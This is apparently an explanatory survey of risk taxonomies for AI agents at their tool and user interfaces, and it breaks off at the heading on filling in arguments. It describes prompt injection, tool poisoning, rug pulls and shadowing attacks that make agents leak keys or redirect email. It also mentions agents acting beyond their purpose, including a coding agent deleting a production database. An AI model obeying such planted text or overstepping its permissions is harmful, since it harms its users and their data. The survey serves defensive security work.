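# Taxonomies of Risks and Mitigations at the Interfaces of AI Agents

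## How AI agents connect to tools, applications and people

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. A model with no tools can only produce text, so its user has to act on that text. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes a person opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email for the model, one step at a time. An agent takes those steps itself, through connections to software and people. Each connection is an interface, a point where information or commands pass between the agent and a tool, an application or a person. Since 2025, security bodies, companies, governments and researchers have published many risk taxonomies for agents, and much of the risk they describe arises at interfaces. A risk taxonomy is a set of named risk categories with a rule for sorting cases into them.

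People use the word "agent" loosely. In a note on Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison complains that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the path in advance and the code calls the model at set points. For example, a program that sends each incoming email to a model for a label, then files it by that label, is a workflow. In an agent, the model directs its own steps and use of tools.

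### The agent loop

An AI office assistant might read its user's email, check a calendar and pay invoices, asking before each payment. The user might type, "Pay the caterer for Tuesday's lunch if the bill looks right."

The model starts from its context, which is all the text it reads before producing output. At first, this contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model plans to find the bill first. It writes a tool call, a structured request for software to run an operation, in this case a search of the inbox for messages from the caterer. The program around the model, not the model itself, runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the context. The model reads the whole context again, now including the bill, and plans its next step. It calls the calendar tool to check how many people came to lunch on Tuesday, and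 the program adds the result to the context. The headcount matches the bill, so the model prepares a payment, and the program asks the user to approve the amount and the account. Once the user approves, the program sends the payment and adds the receipt to the context. The model then writes a short report and stops.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle. In each pass, the model plans and decides whether to call a tool, and any result feeds into the next pass. Developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of passes. Anthropic also describes agents that pause for a person's judgement at checkpoints or when they get stuck.

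Real systems differ in their parts and how they arrange them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes a planner, which breaks the task into steps, from an actor, which carries them out. In a simple agent, one model does both jobs, while larger systems use separate models. The paper also divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. The assistant uses retrieval tools to search the inbox and look up the calendar, and an execution tool to make the payment. Many agents also have memory, so text they read this week can affect what they do next month.

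### What crosses each interface

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Before then, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The project's introductory page compares MCP to a USB-C port, which fits many devices. When the MCP team released the current version on 28 July 2026, it reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

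The protocol has three roles: server, host and client. A server is a program that offers tools and data. The assistant might use one server for email, another for the calendar and a third for payments. The host is the application the user runs. In the current architecture of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the host controls permissions, enforces consent requirements and creates a client for each server. Each client carries messages to and from its one server.

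The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets rules for what a server and an agent send each other. Before any call, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model relies on this text to choose among tools, and the text comes from whoever runs the server. Hiding instructions for the model in it is known as tool poisoning. To call a tool, the agent sends the tool's name and the arguments that the model has filled in. The server then returns the result as text, images, audio, links or structured data, or returns an error worded so that the model can correct its request and try again.

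Those arguments can leak private information. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025), which belongs to the previous version of the specification, the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the context it needs. But the model writes the arguments, and if it copies a line from a confidential email into a payment reference, the payment server receives that line. This is one reason the current specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before calling it.

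The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It also states that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation, while MUST marks a requirement. The specification also does not prescribe how applications involve the user. An application can therefore conform to the standard whether it asks the user before every payment or never asks.

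Many applications offer no tools for agents to call. If the caterer takes payment only through a web page, the assistant has to work as a computer-use agent, which reads a screen and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. Kim and colleagues note that such agents work either from the screen itself or through accessibility interfaces, which describe buttons and text fields to programs such as screen readers. The agent takes in whatever is displayed, including advertisements, pop-ups and messages from strangers as well as the payment form. Unlike a tool call, which names an operation, a click specifies only a position, so its effect depends on what is at that position at that moment.

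A person sends an agent requests, answers, corrections and approvals. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the company's map of AI security risks, adds that a user can also set an instruction to run whenever a certain event occurs. The application also gathers material that nobody meant as a command, such as the contents of recently opened documents. The agent sends back questions, requests for confirmation and reports. Google treats the display of the agent's output as a separate security boundary, because the output may contain outside material and the user's application shows it in a setting the user trusts.

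A single action can cross more than one interface. In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server can interrupt a tool call to request a confirmation or a missing detail. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. When the assistant's user approves the caterer's bill this way, the payment server sends the question through the host, and the user judges the payment by the words and figures on the screen.

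### Data and instructions in the same text

If an ordinary accounting program handled the caterer's bill, the supplier could type anything into the notes field and the program would just store and print it. Programmers have had to work to keep data separate from commands in this way. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, text typed into a form runs as a command to the database. Developers can stop it with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text apart from the command so that the database engine never interprets it as an instruction.

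Language models have no equivalent, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's rules, the user's request and the caterer's email are all the same kind of text in that sequence. Developers can mark some of it as data, or train the model to prioritize certain instructions, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

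Programmers also write most of the steps of conventional software in advance. Kim and colleagues note that an agent can instead decide its workflow from the task and from what it reads along the way. A tester can list the routes through an accounting program, but the assistant's route from inbox to calendar to payment did not exist until the model chose it, and a different email might have led to a different route. Doshi and colleagues trace much of the risk to such combinations of tools, in which each tool works correctly alone.

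Indirect prompt injection exploits both properties. An attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They noted that researchers had previously assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model. In their attacks, the attacker never touched the victim's system, but could leave text on a public page for the model to retrieve or send it directly, for example by email. The office assistant is open to the email route because anyone who knows the user's address can send an "invoice" containing text meant for the assistant, and the inbox search will bring that text into the context.

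Such an email is dangerous because the assistant can make payments. Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, at a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

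Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to declare which one it was using for a given file. As a remedy, Hardy favoured capabilities, objects that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

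The pattern carries over easily to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance it wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In this scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted identity performed every action.

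Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy problem often occur together, but they are different. Indirect prompt injection is a way of getting instructions to a model, and those instructions may only slant a summary. The confused deputy problem is a misuse of authority that can occur without a language model, as it did in Hardy's compiler. David C connects the two by calling the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix the compiler by making it keep its two authorities separate. If a model cannot reliably identify the source of its instructions, the designer has to assume that some confusion will remain and limit the harm it can cause.

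### Attacks, mistakes and misunderstandings

Suppose the assistant sends the caterer's money to the wrong account. An attacker may have planted new bank details in an email. The assistant may have confused two suppliers with similar names. Or the user may have misunderstood the request and approved the full amount, thinking it was a deposit. Google lists accidents like the second, such as an agent emailing the wrong "Mike", separately from actions that an attacker induces.

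Doshi and colleagues describe a case in which an agent discloses private information without an attacker. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar, where it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment. The disclosure was the agent's mistake, but the user had also approved only the new time, without being told what the email would contain.

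Causes can combine in other ways. Kim and colleagues put following an attacker's instructions and making things up in separate categories, but they also describe an attack that involves both. Models sometimes invent names for software packages, and attackers register malicious packages under the most frequently invented names. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A filter for malicious instructions would have found none in the calendar case, and a clearer confirmation screen doesn't help if the agent doesn't ask for confirmation.

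### Taxonomies, threat models and hazard analyses

A risk taxonomy gives people who build, buy and test agents a shared vocabulary, so that a bank and its software supplier can report the same event under the same name. Testers can try each category in turn, and designers can check which categories a proposed control addresses. How well a taxonomy serves these purposes depends on how it sorts risks. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues sorted by threat, with categories such as fraud and information gathering, rather than by technique, so that their scheme would still apply as techniques changed. Under this scheme, an email that gets an assistant to forward private messages counts as information gathering however the attacker words it.

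A threat model describes what is worth protecting in one system, who might attack it, what access each attacker has and how they could use that access to cause harm. For the office assistant, it would record that any stranger can put text into the context by sending an email, that the payment tool can move money, and that the user's approval is the only safeguard against such an email triggering a payment. Taxonomies don't contain these facts, but they can prompt people to look for them, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using up-to-date taxonomies in threat modelling for that purpose.

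Hazard analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as money going to someone to whom the user owes nothing. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss. In this example, the hazard is that the assistant is ready to pay and its only source for the account number is a message that nobody has checked. Either a fraudster or a supplier's typing error can cause that state. Doshi and colleagues identify losses by asking what each person affected by the agent values and then inverting the answer, so a user's wish for privacy becomes the loss "leakage of private information". They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards by examining how the parts of a system control one another.

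## How the general taxonomies sort agent risks

A general taxonomy covers agents of every kind, from office assistants to coding tools. The main ones overlap a good deal, and nearly all cover planted instructions, excessive permissions and untrustworthy outside components. They differ in whether they sort incidents by how an attacker got in, what the agent did wrong, what the organisation lost or which design feature allowed it. The same incident may therefore have different names in different taxonomies.

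*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a case that works well for comparing the taxonomies. An MCP tool accepts commands in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input makes the agent treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then sends the summary and the affected data to an outside address through email or web messaging tools, without exceeding its permissions at any step.

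Sotiropoulos doesn't specify how the attacker's input reaches the agent. The attacker might type the request, hide an instruction in a document that the agent reads, or put false dates in the records. Only some taxonomies can classify the case without this information.

### OWASP's guide and top-ten lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of security risks for people who build and defend software. Its first taxonomy for agents is in *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations. OWASP released the guide on 17 February and version 1.1 in December.

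The guide starts from a diagram of a typical agent's parts and sorts threats through a series of questions about the reader's own agent. The first question is whether the agent works out for itself the steps toward its goal. If it does, three threats apply:

- goal manipulation, in which an attacker redirects the agent's plans
- misaligned and deceptive behaviour, in which the agent breaks rules to reach its goal
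- untraceability, in which nobody can reconstruct the agent's actions afterwards

The second question is whether the agent relies on stored memory. If it does, the reader should consider memory poisoning and cascading hallucinations, in which an invented fact spreads as agents reuse it. A team whose agent has no memory can skip the threats that depend on it. The questions cover threats to a single agent first, then those that arise when agents work together. Because they concern design, a team can answer them before anything has gone wrong.

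Version 1.1 has 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. Besides those five, they include tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, identity spoofing, overwhelming the human reviewer and unexpected code execution. Four concern relations between agents: poisoned communication, rogue agents, people exploiting the trust between agents, and abuse of protocols such as MCP. The last two are manipulation of the user and supply chain compromise, in which harm arrives through a third-party component. OWASP explains in the running text that it has added no supply chain threat because its list for language-model applications already covers the subject, but the table a few pages later includes one as T17.

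The "clean old items" case fits T2, tool misuse, which OWASP defines as manipulation that leads an agent to abuse its tools while staying within its permissions. It also fits T6, goal manipulation, because the attacker has changed the purpose of the clean-up. The two definitions overlap, and OWASP gives agent hijacking, in which an agent takes in manipulated data and acts on it, as an example of both.

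OWASP (2025) published a shorter list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, on 9 December 2025. OWASP says the list draws on more than a year of research and contributions from over 100 people. In their announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe an expert review board with members from the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. They say they designed the entries to respond to incidents, and they name an incident for six of the ten.

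| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email led Microsoft's Copilot to leak data |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q, in which an agent turned legitimate tools to destructive ends |
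| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or reuses credentials that give it too much authority | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or other component from outside changes the agent's behaviour | An exploit involving an MCP tool for GitHub, the code-hosting site |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT, an agent that ran commands it had read on an attacker's web page |
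| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory steers later tasks | An attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent's account is convincing | None |
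| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit, where a coding agent deleted a production database |

Four of the entries have no named incident, though Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that the listed risks "are not theoretical". For these four, Sotiropoulos's slides offer scenarios instead, such as a false alarm that passes from one security agent to the next until they shut down a healthy network. Such failures may well be happening unreported, but a reader can't tell from the list which entries have documented incidents.

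Sotiropoulos files the "clean old items" case under ASI02. An analyst can infer from this label that the agent did harm with tools it had permission to use, so a check on permissions alone would not have caught it. The cause is harder to infer. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI02 as misuse that results from ambiguous prompts, excessive privilege or poisoned inputs, so a careless request and a planted malicious one can both lead to incidents classified as ASI02.

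OWASP also keeps a separate top ten for applications that use language models, whether or not they are agents. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, applies directly to the case. It defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. It gives three root causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. An analyst who files the case here would check whether the agent needed a delete function, whether it needed to send data outside the organisation, and whether it should have deleted anything without approval. These checks are useful however the attacker's input arrived, but they don't help the analyst find out how it got in.

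Excessive agency rose from sixth place in the 2025 edition of OWASP's top 10 to third in the August 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's own announcement (2026) confirms the new position, but only in a statement by Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a backer of the project. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure are still first and second. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the rest in order: supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for retrieval), and improper output handling.

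### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft published its taxonomy in April 2025. Its AI red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, first catalogued failures in Microsoft's own agents. Colleagues across the company then reviewed the categories, and the team refined them by interviewing outside practitioners.

Version 1.0 classifies each failure mode as security or safety, and as novel or existing. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society, as when an agent gives some users worse service than others without being told to. Novel failure modes are those Microsoft has not seen in AI systems without agents, while existing ones also occur in those systems but matter more in agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which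 announced version 2.0, gives examples from version 1.0. Agent impersonation and manipulation of the flow between agents were novel, while memory poisoning and cross-domain prompt injection (Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection) were existing.

The split between novel and existing risks is most helpful to a team that has already tested chatbots and wants to know what to add. It is a poor guide to how dangerous a risk is. Microsoft classes cross-domain prompt injection as an existing risk, but reports that it remained the most reliable way for its testers to get into a system.

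In version 1.0, the "clean old items" case is a security failure, because deleting valid records damages integrity and sending them out breaches confidentiality. If the attacker's instruction came in a document, the case is also an existing failure mode. From this second label, an analyst learns that testers of ordinary chatbots may already know the technique, but neither label records the role of the deletion and email tools.

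Version 2.0, from June 2026, adds seven categories. Some concern material that an agent takes in from outside:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a plugin, MCP server or prompt template changes an agent's behaviour through text in ordinary language, with no malicious code.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the protocols themselves, for example by using one server to override the behaviour of another.
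- **Computer-use agent visual attack:** an image or screen contains instructions that a person would overlook, such as text too small to read.
- **Session context contamination:** data that an attacker introduces early in a session biases the agent's later steps, although no single step looks wrong.

The others are a more mixed group:

- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal, without the attacker fully taking over the agent.
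- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it lacks, and the agent coordinating the work doesn't check.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** the agent reveals its tools, its standing instructions or the rules for when it must seek approval, and an attacker uses them to plan the next step.

Microsoft gives four reasons for the revision. First, OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, became popular within weeks of its launch in January 2026. An early audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. Second, MCP spread, and 99 entries for MCP-related software appeared in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in 2025. Third, computer-use agents moved from research into products. Fourth, the red team had spent twelve months attacking deployed agents. The list includes disclosure because many of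 the team's most damaging attacks depended on details of the system, which testers could often get by asking it.

This is better evidence than version 1.0 had, but outsiders will find it hard to judge. Microsoft describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" without giving the number of tests. Red teams also choose which attacks to try, so their results show which attacks can work but not how often criminals use them. Microsoft reports that the year's findings disproved some of its original predictions, but in the announcement it lists only additions and doesn't identify the predictions that failed.

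Goal hijacking is the best fit for the "clean old items" case in version 2.0, because the attacker's input looks like routine cleanup but changes which records the agent removes. The MCP category would fit only if the attack exploited the protocol or came from the server or the tool's description. The fact that the tool runs over MCP isn't enough, since an uncompromised server can also pass along a harmful command.

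### Attackers, designs and consequences in Kim et al.

Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers on agent security, with a cut-off of October 2025, and built three classifications that an analyst can use together.

Their seven design dimensions describe an agent before any attack:

- **Input trust:** how far the agent relies on outside data
- **Access sensitivity:** how much private data it can reach
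- **Workflow:** whether a developer or the model sets the order of steps
- **Action:** whether it can only reply, or can also retrieve information or change things
- **Memory:** whether it keeps nothing, keeps one session or remembers across sessions
- **Tool:** whether it has no tools, a known set or any it can find
- **User interface:** whether it shows plain text or richer, interactive elements

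Each dimension is a scale, and more flexibility generally gives attackers more options. In the "clean old items" case, an agent that could only retrieve records could not have deleted them. Restricting an agent along the action dimension is therefore a fix that requires no knowledge of the attacker.

An attacker's access at the time of the attack determines which of six vectors, V1 to V6, they can use. An external attacker can only change things the agent may come across, through indirect prompt injection (V1), malicious data without instructions (V2) or tool poisoning (V3). Someone who can write to the agent's input can use direct prompt injection (V4). An attacker with access to the agent's internals can poison its model (V5) or its memory (V6).

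Kim and colleagues then list seven risks. R1 is the agent's exposure through many untrusted interfaces. The next three are faults in how the model handles what it receives: following the wrong instructions (R2), letting data flow without constraint (R3), and hallucinating or making other mistakes (R4). The last three are the consequences: private data leakage (R5), unauthorised actions and data corruption (R6), and resource drain (R7).

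The classification depends on how the attacker influenced the agent, a detail missing from Sotiropoulos's case. A request the attacker types is V4, an instruction hidden in a document is V1, and false dates in the records are V2. In the first two versions, the agent follows the wrong instructions (R2). False dates give it no instruction to follow, so R4, a mistake, seems closer. All three versions end in R6 when the agent deletes the records and R5 when it sends them out. An analyst who can fill in every step has a short account of the incident that includes where to intervene.

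This scheme also has gaps. Kim and colleagues trace data leakage to V1, V2 and V6, and unauthorised actions to V1, V3, V4 and V5. Only V1 is on both lists, but nothing in the case prevents someone with V4 access from causing both harms, so the lists are probably incomplete. Kim and colleagues also call internal attacks less practical because they require access to the agent's parts, yet Microsoft's testers could poison an agent's memory from outside with one successful injection. Readers who assume that V6 is the only route to a poisoned memory will underestimate the risk.

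### Five categories for organisations

The guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), a co-author, announced it on 1 May 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) identifies it as the first guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the agencies' five countries. The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations and has no legal force.

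The agencies describe five categories:

- **Privilege risks** come from excessive access, stolen credentials and impersonated agents. The confused deputy problem belongs here.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- **Behaviour risks** include misunderstood goals, harmful shortcuts, deception, unforeseen abilities and manipulation by attackers.
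- **Structural risks** come from the connections among agents, tools and outside components.
- **Accountability risks** include opaque decisions, unwieldy logs, invented answers and actions that people cannot monitor.

These categories roughly match jobs in an organisation. Whoever manages accounts can start with privilege, system architects with design and structure, and auditors with accountability. This helps divide up the work, but the categories overlap. Third-party components appear under both design and structure. Hallucination is mainly an accountability risk, under accuracy, but it also appears among the structural risks as an error that spreads.

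One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the "clean old items" case. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow the deletion even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. The agencies present this as a behaviour risk, but they explain it by the agent's permissions. The agent is also a confused deputy, which they count as a privilege risk.

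The "clean old items" case also fits both categories. Under behaviour, an analyst would examine how the attacker manipulated the agent. Under privilege, the analyst would ask why one agent could both delete records and send them outside. The categories don't capture one difference between the two cases, which is that the patching agent does what the insider asks, while the clean-up agent also misjudges which records are old. Checking who made the request could stop the first, but even an authorised clean-up could go wrong in the second if the dates are false.

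### Three separate axes in *AgentDoG*

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, makes the most direct objection to taxonomies that put all their categories in one list. Such a list may present prompt injection and unauthorized access as alternatives, even though the first is a source of risk and the second is a result. An incident can easily involve both, so the person labelling it has to choose between two correct answers. The paper criticizes two earlier collections of agent safety tests by name, R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, but the objection also applies to the OWASP lists.

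The laboratory's alternative has three axes, and an analyst gives each incident a label on every one:

- **Risk source** is where the trouble began. There are eight subcategories in four groups: the user's input, the agent's surroundings, external tools, and faults in the agent itself.
- **Failure mode** is how the agent went wrong. Six subcategories concern behaviour, such as flawed planning, improper tool use and acting without confirmation. Five concern harmful content in what the agent writes.
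- **Real-world harm** is the result. The ten kinds include harm to privacy, finances, health, reputation, fairness and public services.

These 29 labels give 880 possible combinations. The laboratory built the taxonomy to train a guardrail, a check that can block or change what an agent does. Its guardrail models read the full record of an agent's actions and observations, assess whether the agent behaved safely, and identify the source, failure and harm. The full record matters because an agent can do something harmful halfway through a task and still finish with a harmless-looking reply.

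For the "clean old items" case, the source again depends on how the input arrived. A malicious request belongs under user input, a planted instruction under indirect prompt injection, and false dates under unreliable information. The failure could be improper tool use, because the agent used a legitimate tool on the wrong records, or an unconfirmed action, because it deleted them without checking. Sending out the data is a privacy and confidentiality harm. The deleted records are harder to place because the closest label, security and system integrity, covers accounts, configurations, code and infrastructure, with no mention of lost data.

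The axes are not as independent as the paper claims. Flawed reasoning is both part of the description of an internal risk source and a failure mode. Unauthorised disclosure is a failure mode that overlaps with privacy harm. The paper also classifies its own example, unauthorised access, inconsistently. The introduction treats it as a real-world harm, while the section on the taxonomy treats it as a way the risk appears in the agent's behaviour. The risk sources also lack separate categories for stored memory and other agents, although both have entries in OWASP's lists.

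### The same case in every scheme

Only the ASI02 label in this table comes from a taxonomy's contributors. The other placements are based on the definitions, and another analyst could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Taxonomy | Where the case goes | What an analyst learns | What an analyst loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, threats guide | T2 tool misuse, or T6 goal manipulation | Which features of the design invite the attack | A single clear label |
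| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, agentic top ten | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Permitted tools did the damage | Whether the cause was malice, ambiguity or excess privilege |
| OWASP, 2026 language-model list | Excessive agency | Which functions, permissions or autonomy to cut | The attacker's way in |
| Microsoft, version 1.0 | Security failure; existing failure mode if a document carried the instruction | Chatbot testers may know the technique | The role of the tools |
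| Microsoft, version 2.0 | Goal hijacking | The attacker changed the task without taking over the agent | The consequences |
| Kim and colleagues | V1, V2 or V4; then R2 or R4; then R5 and R6 | The route, the model's fault and both consequences | A short name, and any full answer while the route is unknown |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Behaviour risk, or privilege risk | Both the agent's conduct and its access need attention | The difference between attack and accident |
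| *AgentDoG* | A source that depends on the route; improper tool use or unconfirmed action; privacy harm | Cause, conduct and result as separate facts | A clear place for the deleted records |

### Short lists or separate axes

The objection to flat lists is logically correct. In OWASP's agentic top ten, supply chain vulnerabilities are an entry point for attackers, tool misuse is something the agent does, and cascading failure is a way for harm to spread. A poisoned plugin that leads an agent to misuse a tool and mislead the next agent belongs under all three. Microsoft's taxonomy had the same problem. Microsoft added goal hijacking because version 1.0 had not sufficiently separated how an attacker compromises an agent from the aim of redirecting it. But the new category sits alongside supply chains, protocols and screens, so the list still mixes criteria.

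How much this matters depends on how people use the list. OWASP offers its agentic top ten as "a clear starting point", and overlap does little harm in a checklist because a tester who tries the same attack under two headings only wastes some time. A team of three with a week to review an agent will find ten memorable names more useful than hundreds of combinations.

Overlap between categories does more damage when people count incidents, as they tend to do with a ranked list. For the 2026 language-model list, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection, which the experts put first, would not have made the top ten on raw incident numbers. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the list's mixture of causes and effects suggests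 another explanation. If a planted instruction makes an application leak customer data, the victim can see the leak but may never find the instruction. A database that allows one label per incident would then record the case as sensitive information disclosure instead of prompt injection. Incident totals can't show which explanation is right, or whether both are. A database with separate fields for cause and effect could at least show how many disclosures have a known cause.

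The position of excessive agency is better supported. Bargury describes it as the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Bargury's company has a commercial interest in agent security, but the agreement also makes sense given the definition. Excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever their cause, so an analyst can recognise a case without knowing whether there was an attacker.

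Separate axes are harder to use in practice because someone has to know where a risk falls on each one. *AgentDoG* works from complete records of what an agent did. Many organisations won't have them, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret. If analysts guess at the source to fill in the field, the extra detail does more harm than good.

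Separate axes are still better for recording incidents, provided that "unknown" is an acceptable answer and an incident can have more than one harm. A short list is still better for deciding what to test first. In the "clean old items" case, the record might list the source as unknown, the failure as improper tool use, and the harms as lost records and leaked data. Investigators could then see that they still need to find out how the attacker's input reached the agent.

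## Risks where agents call tools

The general taxonomies label whole incidents. An analyst can be more exact at the tool interface, because every tool call goes through the same stages: finding a tool and reading its description, choosing it, filling in the arguments, running it under someone's authority, and returning the result. An attacker can interfere at any stage, and each stage can also fail without an attacker.

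### Finding a tool and reading its description

A user can pick the wrong server before the model has read anything. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP, describes attackers who list a server in a public registry under a name that resembles a trusted one. Sometimes connecting is enough to cause harm. The paper cites a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that links applications to remote servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer by sending a crafted web address during login.

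Once a server is connected, its operator can mislead the model through the tools' descriptions. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack tool poisoning and showed the harm it can do. The security company built a tool that adds two numbers, and in the tool's description it included instructions for the model to read private files and copy them into an extra input field. When the researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a popular coding agent, the agent sent the tool's server the user's login keys and a file that typically holds credentials for other MCP servers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the key being sent.

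A server's operator can replace a tool's description after the user has approved the server, so reading the full description at installation isn't enough. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a demonstration in which a malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The new description led the agent to expose the user's messages through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. Honest operators also change their tools, and the NSA warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new functions or access to more data without a new approval.

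A tool description written in good faith can still mislead the model by leaving something out. If the description of the office assistant's payment tool doesn't mention that transfers are final, the model has little reason to check the account number twice. MCP has standard hints for some of these details, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledge that many servers omit the hints and that a malicious server can supply false ones.

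### Choosing among tools

Tool descriptions from all connected servers go into the same context, so text from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description contained a false rule about sending email. Cursor then addressed every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the malicious tool. Someone reviewing the session would see a normal call to the trusted email tool, except for the address in its arguments.

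Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. Shen and colleagues use the same word for a different problem, in which a malicious tool takes the name of a trusted one. Names can also collide by accident. The Model Context Protocol recommends unique tool names only within a single server, so two honest servers may both offer a tool called "search". It advises applications to add a prefix identifying the server, but not to rely on the name a server gives itself, since that may not be unique either. According to the NSA, some applications look up tool names automatically in public registries, and attackers have used matching names to get their own code loaded.

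An operator may also word a tool's description just to get the tool chosen more often, which Shen and colleagues call preference manipulation. This need not involve theft, since a supplier of flight searches has a commercial reason to want an agent's traffic.

The model can choose badly even when no one has manipulated it. Suppose the assistant has one tool that pays from the user's own account and another that pays from the company's. If the model calls a third tool that doesn't exist, the server returns an error, but if it picks the wrong one of the two, the call is valid and the payment goes through. Agents also interpret the same request differently. In an NSA example, a travel assistant connects a request to an earlier email about holiday plans, while another assistant treats it as new.

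### Filling in the arguments

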